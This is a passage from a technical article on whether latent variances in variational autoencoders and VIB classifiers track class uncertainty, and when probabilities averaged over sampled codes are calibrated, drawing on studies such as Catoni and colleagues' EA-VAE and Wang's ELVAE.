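The latent distribution is narrowest where the class is least certain. Noise in the code raises the average loss most at p = 0.5, where the log loss curves most. At p = 0.99 the loss is nearly straight, so a bad draw raises it only slightly more than a good draw lowers it. If the logit separates 4s from 9s, an ambiguous digit therefore has a narrower distribution than an obvious 4, and anyone who uses latent width to measure uncertainty about the class will rank the two digits in the wrong order.

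Sample spread still ranks them correctly, because the slope of the probability falls faster than the width grows. When β is small compared with the curvature, the two formulas combine to give a spread of about √(βp(1−p)). The classifier's weight a cancels out, leaving only the training setting β and the probability p at the mean code. In this simplified model, the spread therefore gives no information beyond p.

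The expansion is accurate at p = 0.5 but less accurate at p = 0.99, where a latent distribution of width 0.24 covers parts of the curve with quite different curvature. Minimising the exact loss at the same mean code gives a width of 0.21, which doesn't change any of the comparisons. With ten classes, the curvature in any direction of code space is the variance of the ten logits' slopes in that direction, weighted by the class probabilities. This curvature also approaches zero as the probability of one class approaches 1.

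The width of the latent distribution shrinks roughly as the square root of the KL weight β, so making β 100 times smaller makes the distribution about ten times narrower. This fits Alemi and colleagues' finding that the encoder's standard deviations tended to zero as β did. Without the KL term, sampling noise only adds to the expected loss, so training removes it.

They also trained VIB classifiers with two-dimensional codes at increasing values of β and drew the encoder distributions of 1,000 test images as ellipses. As β rose, the ellipses grew relative to the distances between images, and the classes began to overlap. At β = 0.1, the ellipses of images from the same class overlapped so much that it was hard to tell from a code which image it came from. The classifier still predicted well, because a wide distribution doesn't harm a prediction as long as its codes stay on the correct side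 of the class boundary.

### Factorised Gaussians

In the linear model with β = 1, the encoder distribution can match the exact posterior. In most VAEs it can't, partly because the encoder outputs a separate standard deviation for each coordinate but no correlations. This makes the approximation factorised, meaning that its coordinates are independent.

Suppose the exact posterior p has two coordinates, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9. Its contours are long, thin ellipses along the diagonal. VAE training minimises KL(q ‖ p), which becomes large if the approximate posterior q often produces codes that are very unlikely under p. A factorised Gaussian with the correct variances would put much of its mass outside the thin ellipse. The best factorised Gaussian therefore has a variance of only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 in each coordinate, which is the variance of that coordinate under p when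 the other is known.

A different measure of fit would not fully solve the problem. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024) proves that a factorised approximation to a correlated distribution can match at most one of three quantities: the variances, the precisions (the diagonal of the inverse covariance matrix), or the generalised variance (the determinant of the covariance matrix). In the example, the three choices give different answers.

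| Quantity matched | Variance of each coordinate | Divergence that achieves it for Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
| Precisions | 0.19 | KL(q ‖ p), as in a VAE |
| Generalised variance | 0.44 | A Rényi divergence of intermediate order |
| Variances | 1 | KL(p ‖ q) |

The theorem holds for any choice of approximation. Minimising KL(p ‖ q) would give the correct variances, but it requires averaging over the exact posterior, which is intractable.

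The factorised approximation can make sampled class probabilities vary too little or too much, because a classifier responds to a combination of latent coordinates. If its logit is z₁ + z₂, the logit's variance is 3.8 under the exact posterior and 0.38 under the factorised one, a tenth of the exact value. If the logit is z₁ − z₂, the exact variance is 0.2 and the factorised variance is again 0.38, nearly twice the exact value. The usual summary that variational inference underestimates uncertainty is therefore only partly right for class probabilities.

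The error can also be worst where the reported uncertainty is smallest. Turner, Berkes and Sahani studied a chain of latent variables in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series models*. Each variable equals λ times the previous one plus noise of variance σ². A factorised approximation does not pass uncertainty from one variable to its neighbours. Without informative data, it gives each variable inside the chain a variance of σ²/(1 + λ²). If σ² is 1 − λ², the true variance is always 1, but the approximation reports 0.105 when λ = 0.9 and 0.010 when λ = 0.99, so it becomes less accurate and reports less uncertainty as the dependence gets stronger.

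A model can score well on its training objective and still make such errors. In the two-coordinate example, the KL divergence from the factorised Gaussian to the exact posterior is only 0.83 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), despite a fivefold error in variance. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (2023) gives a case in which every variance is too small by a constant factor while the gap in entropy per coordinate becomes arbitrarily small. With 100 coordinates and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, the factorised variances are about a tenth of the true ones, yet the gap is 0.03 nats per coordinate. The gap is small because shrinking the variances lowers the entropy and dropping the correlations raises it by nearly as much.

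### How the decoder adapts

In these examples the exact posterior stays fixed while the approximation adjusts to it. A VAE also learns its decoder, and can raise the ELBO by making the exact posterior easier to approximate. Kumar and Poole show that an encoder distribution with independent coordinates pushes the decoder towards a Jacobian J with orthogonal columns, so that different coordinates change the image in unrelated ways. This weakens the correlations between coordinates in the exact posterior.

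Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured this adaptation. They trained one VAE on MNIST with factorised Gaussians and another with a more flexible family of distributions. Then they found the best factorised Gaussian for each image separately and measured its KL divergence from the exact posterior. The divergence averaged 1.4 nats for the decoder trained with factorised Gaussians and 24.6 nats for the other. Extra decoder capacity also reduced the divergence, from 3.9 nats with no hidden layers to 1.6 nats with four.

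This reduces the error but changes what the latent width describes. The encoder distribution may be close to the trained model's exact posterior, but training has pushed the model towards posteriors that a factorised Gaussian can fit. Turner and colleagues found a similar bias in their time series, where learning underestimated λ because the ELBO is tighter when successive variables depend less on each other.

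### One encoder for every input

The encoder may not output the best Gaussian for a given image. Classical variational inference optimises a new mean and variance for each input. A VAE instead trains a single network to predict them for all inputs, an approach called amortised inference. This makes prediction fast but introduces errors on individual inputs.

Cremer and colleagues split the gap between log p(x) and the ELBO into two parts. The approximation gap is what remains with the best distribution in the chosen family. The amortisation gap is the further loss from using the encoder's output in place of that best distribution. To separate them, they took trained VAEs, optimised a fresh mean and variance for each image, and estimated log p(x) with expensive sampling methods. These are their results for factorised Gaussians on training images, in nats:

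| Data | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10, one bit per colour channel) | 14.8 | 37.5 |

On the harder images, most of the loss came from the encoder. The figures for photographs come from only 100 images, and the others from 1,000. All of the figures depend on the architecture. For example, when Cremer and colleagues retrained a purely linear encoder for a fixed MNIST decoder, its amortisation gap was 43 nats.

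A gap in nats could come from a misplaced mean code or a wrong width, but there is a reason to expect widths that are too small. If the best distribution for a coordinate is Gaussian, halving its width adds 0.32 nats to the gap, and doubling it adds 0.81. Suppose two inputs need the same mean code but variances of 0.1 and 0.4, and the encoder gives both the same output. Training then averages the two precisions, which gives a variance of 0.16, well below the average variance of 0.25.

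On FashionMNIST, enlarging the encoder from 200 to 500 units per hidden layer reduced the amortisation gap from 4.2 to 3.1 nats on training images. However, Cremer and colleagues found that a larger encoder overfitted, which worsened its ELBO on held-out images. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues for deliberately restricting the encoder's capacity to guard against overfitting in both the encoder and the decoder. Widths that look right on training images may therefore be wrong on new ones.

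Because the ELBO requires no label, a VAE user can check the encoder's mean and variance for a test image by optimising both directly and comparing the results with the encoder's output. This check is impossible for a VIB classifier at prediction time, because its loss contains the label being predicted.

### Posterior collapse

Sometimes the encoder distribution for a coordinate is almost identical to the prior for every input, and the decoder ignores that coordinate. This is called posterior collapse. Lucas and colleagues count a coordinate as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior is below a small threshold for nearly all inputs.

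Suppose training can also change w in the one-dimensional model, with the data variance at 5 and v still at 1. For β below 5, the best slope satisfies w² = 5 − β, and the latent variance becomes β/5. At β = 1 this gives w = 2 and a variance of 0.2, as before. At β = 4 the slope falls to 1 and the variance rises to 0.8, compared with 0.5 when w was fixed at 2. At β = 5 the slope reaches zero, so the encoder distribution equals the prior and the decoder models all variation in the data as noise.

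With many pixels, the same comparison applies to each principal component, a direction in which the images vary. In a linear VAE, a coordinate avoids collapse only if the variance along its component exceeds βv. To test how far this holds for deep VAEs, Lucas and colleagues trained networks with 200 latent coordinates on MNIST at several fixed noise variances. They found that 90% of the coordinates collapsed at a variance of 10, 27% at 1 and 3% at 0.1. The trend was less regular on CelebA, a set of face photographs, where 81% collapsed at a variance of 10, 3% at 1 and 33% at 0.1. Noise variance clearly matters in a deep network, but it isn't the only factor.

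Many researchers had blamed the KL term for posterior collapse, but Lucas and colleagues proved that in a linear VAE the ELBO adds no local maxima to those the exact likelihood already has. They argued that learning the noise variance is necessary for a full latent representation. However, *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022), which also analyzes values of β other than 1, concludes that collapse can occur or fail to occur whether or not the model learns this variance. The MNIST experiments give that conclusion some support. When the networks learned the variance, they ended with similar values between 1.2 and 1.3, but the share of collapsed coordinates still ranged from 23% to 74% depending on the starting value.

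Collapse can mislead anyone who uses latent width as an uncertainty signal. A collapsed coordinate has a width of 1 for every input, which suggests high uncertainty, but it has no effect on the output. Suppose 55 of 200 coordinates have collapsed and the 145 informative ones each have a width of 0.1, so the average width is 0.35. If the informative coordinates all double in width, the average rises only to 0.42.

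A VIB classifier can collapse too. In Alemi and colleagues' experiments with 256-dimensional codes, the error rate rose sharply once β exceeded about 0.01. The codes then carried less than 3.3 bits about the image, the minimum needed to distinguish ten equally common classes.

### Widths learned from pixels

A VAE can avoid collapse and still have widths that carry little information about the class. Zhang, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *RST*, distinguish codes that no longer depend on the input from codes that remain active but no longer encode a factor of interest. The second failure is a risk for the 4s and 9s, whose label depends on very few pixels.

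Suppose one coordinate controls stroke thickness and another controls the gap between the top strokes. A unit change in thickness alters 100 pixels by 0.5 each, while a unit change in the gap alters only 4 pixels by 0.5 each. With β = 1 and a pixel noise variance of 1, w²/v is 25 for thickness and 1 for the gap, so their latent widths are 0.20 and 0.71. The gap, which decides the class, is more uncertain than thickness for every digit, whether ambiguous or clear, because it affects fewer pixels.

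If a classifier's logit for "4" is four times the gap coordinate, an obvious 4 with a mean code of 1.5 has a logit of 6 and a probability of 0.998. Sampling the code gives the logit a standard deviation of 2.8 and lowers the average probability to about 0.96. If the programmer had set the pixel noise variance to 0.01, the latent width would be 0.10 and sampling would hardly change the probability, even though the digit is equally legible in both cases. A classifier trained on sampled codes, as in M1, could learn a smaller weight to compensate for the noise, but the same weight applies to all digits, so it can't correct for the width of each one.

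## Does the latent width grow when an input is ambiguous, damaged or unfamiliar?

If latent width measures uncertainty, it should be large for a blurred digit, a digit halfway between two classes, or a photograph of a shoe. Some systems already depend on this. *I Know What I Don't Know* (2026) describes one that encodes pieces of evidence with a VAE and gives less weight to those with higher latent variance, on the assumption that ambiguous or contradictory evidence produces broad distributions.

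In *Uncertainty in Latent Representations of Variational Autoencoders Optimized for Visual Tasks*, Catoni, Milone and colleagues (2024) tested whether the latent width grows for such inputs, using natural images, digits, clothing and chest X-rays. In standard VAEs, it mostly did not. When they changed the decoder, the width responded to many of the same inputs, but not all. They have since revised and enlarged the study.

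### What Bayes' rule requires

Lowering the contrast of a photograph until the image is blank removes all evidence about which edges the scene contains. If the codes describe edges, the posterior should then equal the prior. As the contrast rises, the mean codes of different images should move away from the prior's mean and from each other, and each posterior should become narrower.

Whether to expect a wider latent distribution depends on the generative model. For a blank input, x = 0, the linear VAE with w = 2 and v = 1 gives the exact posterior, with a mean code of 0 and a latent variance of 0.2. In that model an image can be faint only if its codes are near zero, so a blank image is strong evidence for codes near zero. Catoni and colleagues instead assume that contrast varies separately from content, so a blank image leaves the content unknown.

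### Faint, blurred and noisy inputs

The contrast test used a VAE with 1,800 latent coordinates, trained on 40-by-40-pixel patches of natural images. It grouped the test patches by contrast, measured as the standard deviation of the pixel intensities, and averaged the latent variance over the coordinates that contributed to reconstruction. The mean codes spread out as contrast rose, as they should, but the latent variance did not fall, and at low contrast it did not approach the prior's. In the first version of the study, a blank patch had an average latent variance of 0.17, compared with 1 under the prior.

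The result was similar for chest X-rays. Catoni and colleagues trained a VAE with 20 latent coordinates on a public collection of 112,120 X-rays, then gave it test images with increasing amounts of blur or random pixel noise. The average latent width stayed low and almost constant, even when the damage made the original image unrecognisable.

Astronomers had found the same problem earlier. In *Dimensionality Reduction of SDSS Spectra with Variational Autoencoders*, Portillo, Parejko and colleagues (2020) took a galaxy spectrum with a very high signal-to-noise ratio, about 82, and encoded many copies with different amounts of added noise. The mean codes scattered more widely as the noise increased, but the encoder's latent variances barely changed. The scatter was larger than the latent variance below a signal-to-noise ratio of 25, where about 90% of the spectra fall. The training loss used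 each spectrum's noise level, but the encoder did not receive it, so Portillo and colleagues suggest adding it as an input.

Decoded samples can still vary more where an image is damaged. *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares several variational methods for recovering images from damaged ones. The samples from every method varied about five times more on corrupted pixels than on intact ones. This variation is in the decoder's output and can be large even when the latent distribution is narrow. The result also doesn't show whether the variation matches real ambiguity about what the image depicts, as the paper states.

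### Unfamiliar and in-between images

Catoni and colleagues tested a VAE with five latent coordinates, trained only on MNIST digits, on unfamiliar images, including chest X-rays, natural images and digits with shuffled pixels. The decoder produced digit-like shapes, and the unfamiliar images had latent widths no larger than those of real digits.

They also averaged all the digits pixel by pixel, which produced an unreadable blur. Its latent width was 0.17, and 49% of real digits had a larger one, so width alone does not distinguish the blur from a typical digit.

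To create images between two classes, they averaged the mean codes of all test images of each digit and decoded each average into a representative image. They then blended pairs of these images in varying proportions and encoded each blend. If width measures uncertainty about the digit, it should peak near the middle of the range, but it did so for only 14 of the 45 digit pairs.

A blend differs slightly from an ambiguous digit. In an equal blend of a 2 and a 5, strokes that belong to only one of them appear at half brightness, whereas a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9 has strokes of normal brightness. The blending test therefore mixes ambiguity with unfamiliarity. Catoni and colleagues justify the test partly by saying that blends fall in regions of pixel space that the VAE rarely saw in training.

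The latent width of a standard VAE sometimes rises for unfamiliar inputs. In another experiment, a VAE was trained on features that a pretrained image classifier had computed from photographs of ball players. Photographs of scuba divers had very large latent widths, larger than those of desks, wall clocks and bookcases. The divers' underwater scenes and colours were very different from the training photographs, but a user can't rely on this response because the same kind of signal fails for shuffled digits.

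Other encoders can be designed so that the latent width grows for unfamiliar inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Scientific Machine Learning* describes an autoencoder whose latent variances come from Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions whose variance grows away from the training data. This 2025 paper reports a total latent variance of 0.46 for familiar zeros and 2.49 for unfamiliar sevens. The reconstruction error also rose about fivefold, so in this example that much simpler signal would have separated the two digits too.

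### More samples and dropout did not help

The standard VAE estimates its reconstruction term from a single sampled code, and one might suspect that this makes the widths too small. Catoni and colleagues checked with importance-weighted autoencoders. These draw k codes for each training image and maximise

E[log (1/k) Σ_i p(x|z_i) p(z_i) / q(z_i|x)]

The weighted codes can represent a more flexible distribution than the one the encoder outputs. Catoni and colleagues trained models with k = 5, 10 and 50 on the natural-image patches and estimated each latent variance from 15 samples of the more flexible distribution. The variance still did not reflect the lack of information in low-contrast patches.

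They also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off units in the network during prediction as well as training. They ran the encoder several times for each image and added the variance of the mean codes across runs to the average latent variance. With dropout probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, the total did no better than the standard VAE's latent variance on the average digit, the blends and the foreign images.

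The linear VAE suggests why neither method was enough. Even its exact posterior for a blank input has a variance of 0.2, so raising the variance to 1 requires changing the generative model, not just approximating its posterior more closely.

### A variable for scale

Catoni and colleagues made one latent coordinate into a positive scaling variable, s, that multiplies the decoder's output:

reconstruction = s f(z) + b

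Here f is the decoder, z contains the remaining codes and b is an optional constant. The encoder infers both s and z from the image. If s is zero, z has no effect on the reconstruction, so only the KL term affects the distribution of z, and that term is smallest when the distribution equals the prior. A small s has nearly the same effect.

In the one-dimensional linear model with β = 1, the scaling variable replaces the slope w by sw, so the latent variance becomes

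1 / (1 + s²w²/v)

With w = 2 and v = 1, the width now depends on the input through s.

| Scaling variable s | Latent variance | Latent width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The KL term also favors a small s for a faint image. With s fixed at 1, a coordinate of a blank image has a mean code of 0 and a variance of 0.2, which adds 0.40 nats of KL divergence, or 40 nats for 100 such coordinates. If log s has a standard Gaussian prior, moving s to 0.1 adds only about 2.7 nats, and all 100 widths can then return almost to 1. Catoni and colleagues call the model an explaining-away VAE, or EA-VAE, because one change in s explains the faintness that would otherwise require a change in every coordinate.

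This model passed most of the tests that the standard VAE had failed. On natural images, the latent variance fell as contrast rose, and it matched the prior's when the contrast was below the model's assumed pixel noise. The width rose steadily as X-rays became blurrier or noisier. When two digits were blended, the width peaked near the middle of the blend for 44 of the 45 pairs. An image made by averaging digits had a width of 0.36. Only about one real digit in 10,000 had a greater width, but 0.36 is still far below the prior's width of 1.

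For foreign images, Catoni and colleagues analysed a linear decoder with D latent coordinates. When the codes explain much more of the image than noise does,

s²(D + log s) ∝ ‖x‖² cos²(x, x̂)

where ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a vector of pixels and x̂ is its reconstruction. The cosine is close to 1 if the decoder can reproduce the image and close to 0 if it can reproduce almost none of it. An image unlike the training data therefore tends to have a small s and wide latent distributions.

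The same formula implies that the width can miss some changes to an image. The product ‖x‖ cos(x, x̂) is the length of the reconstruction, so s depends only on the part of the image that the decoder can reproduce. If a digit gains a pattern that the decoder can't produce, ‖x‖ rises and the cosine falls by the same factor, so s and the width stay the same. In their experiments, Catoni and colleagues rescaled noisy and foreign images to the usual range of intensities. For noisy images, rescaling shrinks the part that the decoder can reproduce, which makes them easier to detect than a normal digit with an extra pattern. A nonlinear decoder may behave differently, but the formula gives reason to doubt that the EA-VAE's width flags every kind of foreign content.

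When both models were trained on small chest X-rays and tested on digits and clothing, the EA-VAE did about as well as the standard VAE, and neither model's widths approached the prior's. In the experiment with ball players, the EA-VAE separated furniture and clocks from the training class more consistently, but the standard VAE separated photographs of grooms more strongly. The EA-VAE's weaker separation of grooms is defensible, since grooms and ball players are both people, but it means the width depends on which differences the model has learned to ignore.

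### A classifier trained on the codes

Catoni and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each model's codes, as in M1, to test whether better latent widths affect predictions. They kept the VAE or EA-VAE fixed and drew new codes for the digits in each of 1,000 training epochs. The classifier had two hidden layers of 50 units and a softmax output. At test time, they averaged its probabilities over sampled codes and computed the entropy.

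For blends of two digits, the entropy was higher with the EA-VAE's codes than with the standard VAE's. A paired t-test comparing the models on entropy summed over the intermediate blends gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. Entropy was also higher with the EA-VAE for chest X-rays and shuffled digits. Changing the generative model therefore changed the class probabilities, even though the classifiers had the same design.

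This is evidence for the unfamiliarity test, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are calibrated. Neither the paper nor its supplement gives an accuracy, log loss, Brier score or calibration error for these classifiers. Entropy can rise while calibration gets worse. Suppose a two-class classifier is right 90% of the time and always gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9. If noisier codes lower that probability to 0.7 without changing any prediction, the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.88 bits and the expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.20.

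These test images can't be used to check calibration because they lack correct labels. Neither the photograph of a shoe nor a chest X-ray shows a digit, and a blend of a 2 and a 5 has a correct label only if one defines it, for example by how often human readers call the image a 2. Measuring calibration would require testing both classifiers on labelled digits, including naturally ambiguous and damaged ones.

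Entropy also has limits as a measure of unfamiliarity. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that uncertainty about an input's label differs from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. They examined photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and chose ones that show objects from several classes. These photographs came from the training distribution, but classifiers were unusually uncertain about them, and uncertainty scores separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 60%. In a wider comparison of 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

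### Does a latent variance predict anything?

A latent variance could change when an input is damaged and still be little help in identifying wrong predictions. *ELVAE* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes between defining a variance precisely, using it to set the amount of noise in sampled codes, and showing that it predicts reliability, which requires experiments.

ELVAE is a VAE that splits the variance of each latent coordinate in two. Its encoder outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, where β is a parameter of the distribution and not the KL weight. To generate a code, the model draws a variance σ² from an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α and β, draws a centre μ from a Gaussian with mean γ and variance σ²/ν, and finally draws z from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². This gives

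variance of the centre = β / [ν(α − 1)]

average variance around the centre = β / (α − 1)

Wang calls the variance of the centre "epistemic". The ratio of the two variances is 1/ν.

The training images can't determine how the variance splits between the centre and the spread around it, even though the definitions of the two are exact. *Theoretical Study on the Evidential Learning-based Variational Autoencoder* (2026), a companion paper by Wang, shows that the overall distribution of z depends on ν and β only through c = β(1 + 1/ν). With α = 3 and c = 2, for example, the total variance is 1. Setting ν = 1 splits it in half, while ν = 4 assigns 0.2 to the centre and 0.8 to the variance around it. The codes have the same distribution in both cases, and so does the reconstruction loss. The split therefore depends on the prior and the KL term, and changing the prior can change how the same inputs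 rank.

Wang tested whether images with a large centre variance are more sensitive to noise in their codes. For each of 10,000 test images, the decoder produced one image from γ and others from γ plus Gaussian noise with the centre variance the encoder had assigned. A separate classifier, trained on real images, labelled all the decoded images. Wang counted how often noise changed the label, and compared the fifth of each class with the highest centre variance to the fifth with the lowest. Averaged over three training runs, label changes were 1.98 times as common in the high group for MNIST and 1.66 times as common for FashionMNIST.

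That comparison is partly circular, because images with a higher centre variance also received more noise. Wang therefore repeated it with two controls. In one, every image in a class received the class's median noise level in each coordinate. In the other, images in the same class exchanged their noise levels at random. Both controls gave ratios of about 1.33 for MNIST and 1.16 for FashionMNIST. About a third of the excess over 1 remained for MNIST and a quarter for FashionMNIST, so most of the original effect came from the amount of noise. One FashionMNIST training run had a ratio of only 1.04 with equal noise.

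In a stricter test on one trained MNIST model, Wang gave all images noise of the same total size, spread equally over the latent coordinates. Label changes were 1.69 times as common for images with a high average 1/ν as for those with a low one (95% interval 1.45 to 1.97). The ratio was 1.42 for the centre variance but 0.76 for the variance around the centre, so images with more variance around the centre were less sensitive to noise. This fits the earlier result that training allows wide distributions where changes in the code do little harm. When Wang switched to a more accurate classifier and divided the noise among the coordinates in the proportions the encoder had learned, the ratio was 1.00 for the variance around the centre and 1.68 for 1/ν.

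Sensitivity to noise is still different from reliability. Wang also asked whether each signal could identify images that the classifier misread when the decoder used γ, or the mean code of a standard VAE, without any noise. These are the AUROCs:

| Signal | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ELVAE centre variance | 53.5% | 46.8% |
| Standard VAE latent variance | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| ELVAE reconstruction error | 63.0% | 61.8% |
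| Standard VAE reconstruction error | 64.5% | 61.7% |

The centre variance was slightly worse than chance at predicting errors on FashionMNIST, and in all three training runs, images with a high centre variance had fewer errors than those with a low one. The ordinary VAE's latent variance predicted errors a little better than ELVAE's more elaborate signal, but reconstruction error was the best predictor for both models. Wang's classifier took decoded images as input rather than latent codes, so the figures measure the combined errors of the decoder and classifier. A classifier trained directly on the codes could make different mistakes.

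## When are class probabilities averaged over sampled codes calibrated?

Averaging over a wide distribution of codes pulls class probabilities away from 0 and 1, even when the latent width doesn't predict errors. The averaged probabilities are calibrated if the spread of the codes matches real uncertainty about whatever determines the label. If the encoder itself adds the spread, as in a VIB classifier, averaging makes an otherwise ideal classifier underconfident. Many real networks are overconfident before averaging, so averaging can partly correct them.

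### The procedure and two alternatives

To classify an input by sampling, the model runs the encoder, draws S codes, applies the softmax to each code's logits and averages the resulting probabilities.

In their FashionMNIST study, Alemi and colleagues described the sampled codes as an "effective ensemble" of predictions. Sampling several codes took little extra computation because the encoder, which accounts for most of the computation, runs only once.

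Instead of averaging probabilities, a model can classify the mean code alone, or average the logits and then apply the softmax. For the doubtful digit whose three codes give "4" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the logits in a two-class problem are 2.20, 0.41 and −0.85. Their mean is 0.59, which gives a probability of 0.64, compared with 0.60 from averaging the probabilities. If the classifier is a linear layer with a softmax, averaging the logits of many codes gives the same answer as classifying the mean code, so the latent width has no effect. The width does affect the averaged probabilities, because the softmax is nonlinear.

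### Sampling as a temperature

With two classes, the size of this effect has a simple approximate formula. Suppose the logit for class 1 is Gaussian across sampled codes, with mean m and variance v. The average of the logistic function over a Gaussian has no closed form, but the logistic curve is close to Φ(λa), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and a is the logit. Choosing λ² = π/8 gives the two curves the same slope at zero. The average of Φ over a Gaussian is exact:

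E[Φ(λa)] = Φ(λm / √(1 + λ²v))

Converting back to the logistic function gives the probit approximation:

averaged probability ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T)), with T = √(1 + πv/8)

For a mean logit of 2, the results are as follows.

| Logit variance v | Divisor T | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.78 |

These values are within 0.003 of those from numerical integration. Sampling therefore acts much like temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data. With sampling, however, T varies from input to input and is not fitted to observed frequencies. The averaged probability of 0.78 is calibrated if class 1 is correct for 78% of such inputs. If class 1 is correct for 88% of them, the probability from the mean code was already calibrated, and sampling has made the prediction underconfident.

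Training might produce latent widths like those of the simplified VIB classifier with a logit weight of 4 and a KL weight of 0.01. These widths imply a T of about 1.01 when the mean code gives a probability of 0.5, 1.02 when it gives 0.9, and 1.17 when it gives 0.99. Sampling therefore barely changes the first two probabilities and lowers the third to about 0.98. This would improve calibration if only the most confident predictions were overconfident, but the KL weight determines the size of the correction whether or not those predictions are overconfident.

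Sampling cannot change which class has the higher probability in the two-class Gaussian case, but it can change which has the highest when there are three classes. Suppose the mean logits are 0, 0.6 and 0.5, and sampling moves the first to 4 or −4 with equal probability. The first class has the lowest probability at the mean code, 0.22, but the highest averaged probability, 0.47.

### How many codes are enough?

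The average of the class probabilities from S sampled codes is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole encoder distribution. Its standard error is the standard deviation of those probabilities divided by √S. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the standard error is 0.2 with one code, about 0.06 with 12, and 0.01 with 400. If the full average is 0.55, an estimate from 12 codes falls below 0.5 in about a fifth of runs, so the same digit can get a different label on a second run.

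For most inputs, class probabilities vary less than this across sampled codes. Alemi and colleagues found that predictions from a few dozen codes had surprisingly little variance on FashionMNIST. Averaging over more codes reduces only the Monte Carlo error, so if the exact average is miscalibrated, the estimate converges to a miscalibrated probability.

In their earlier work on MNIST, Alemi and colleagues compared predictions from one sampled code with predictions averaged over 12, across a wide range of KL weights. They averaged error rates over five training runs. Using 12 codes gave fewer errors at intermediate KL weights, but the advantage disappeared roughly where the classifier performed best. They suggested that this might be a way to choose the KL weight without a validation set, though they did not study the idea extensively. At a KL weight of 0.001, the VIB classifier had a test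 error of 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. On deliberately altered images, replacing the 12 codes with the mean code made no noticeable difference.

The lower error therefore seems to come mainly from noise during training, and at a well-chosen KL weight, averaging at prediction time adds little accuracy. This doesn't show whether averaging improves calibration, because the error rate depends only on which class gets the highest probability.

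### Training scores one code at a time

A VIB classifier's training loss differs from the loss of the prediction it eventually makes. During training, the loss for an input with label y is the average of −log p(y|z) over codes. At prediction time, the classifier averages first, and its log loss is −log of the average. Since −log is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

−log E[p(y|z)] ≤ E[−log p(y|z)]

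If the doubtful digit's true label is "4", the three codes have log losses of 0.11, 0.51 and 1.20, with a mean of 0.61. The averaged probability of 0.6 has a log loss of 0.51. *The Role of Mutual Information in Variational Classifiers* (Vera, Rey Vega and Piantanida, 2021) explains that training uses the mean log loss because the full average probability usually requires too much computation. The two losses are equal if the encoder is deterministic, or if every code for the input gives the label the same probability.

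In *PACᵐ-Bayes*, Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2020) studied the same gap for distributions over network weights. They trained on the negative logarithm of the probability averaged over m draws of the weights, which can be a one-line change in code. By Jensen's inequality, this loss lies between the average loss of single draws and the loss of the averaged prediction, and it moves towards the latter as m grows.

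Jensen's inequality guarantees that averaging class probabilities over sampled codes improves the expected log loss compared with using one random code. It doesn't establish whether averaging is better than using the mean code, or guarantee that the averaged probabilities are calibrated.

### Two images and a noisy code

A small example shows how these questions differ. Suppose there are only two equally common images, A and B. Image A is always a 4 and image B is always a 9, so the image determines the label. The encoder gives image A code a with probability 0.8 and code b with probability 0.2, and these probabilities are swapped for image B.

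The ideal classifier gives each label a probability equal to its actual frequency given the code. Image A produces 80% of the occurrences of code a, so the classifier gives "4" a probability of 0.8. For code b, it gives "4" a probability of 0.2.

A forecast from one sampled code is calibrated because it always gives one of the labels a probability of 0.8 and that label is correct 80% of the time.

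For image A, the average over codes gives "4" a probability of

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Image B gets the same probability for "9". Since image A is always a 4 and image B is always a 9, the classifier is underconfident when it gives the correct label a probability of 0.68. Using only the most likely code raises this to 0.8, which is still underconfident.

| Forecast | Probability of the true label | Calibration | Log loss | Brier score |
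|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled code | 0.8 or 0.2 | Correct | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Average over all codes | 0.68 | Underconfident by 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Most likely code | 0.8 | Underconfident by 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

The log loss for one code is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50. Averaging lowers it to 0.39 but makes the forecast miscalibrated. The single-code forecast loses information about the image because it comes from the wrong code a fifth of the time. The average differs between A and B, so it identifies the image perfectly, but its probabilities are underconfident. Under a proper score, the gain from the extra information outweighs the penalty for miscalibration.

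The problem appears as soon as there are two codes. If both are a, the averaged probability of "4" is still 0.8. But if the codes are independent, the odds that the image is A are 16 to 1, so "4" is correct 94% of the time. Averaging blends in the second code's prediction instead of using that code as further evidence about which image the encoder received.

Multiplying the odds from the codes would be correct here, but not for an image that is itself ambiguous. If the classes are equally common and twelve codes each give a probability of 0.6, multiplying their odds gives a probability of 0.99, even if only 60% of such images belong to that class. Drawing more codes can help identify the image, but it cannot add information about the label that the image lacks.

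Training on the log of the average probability would also help only partly. With the encoder fixed, the best classifier would give "4" a probability of 1 given code a and 0 given code b. The average would rise from 0.68 to 0.8 and the log loss would fall to 0.22, but 0.8 is still underconfident when "4" is certain.

### Why any spread breaks calibration

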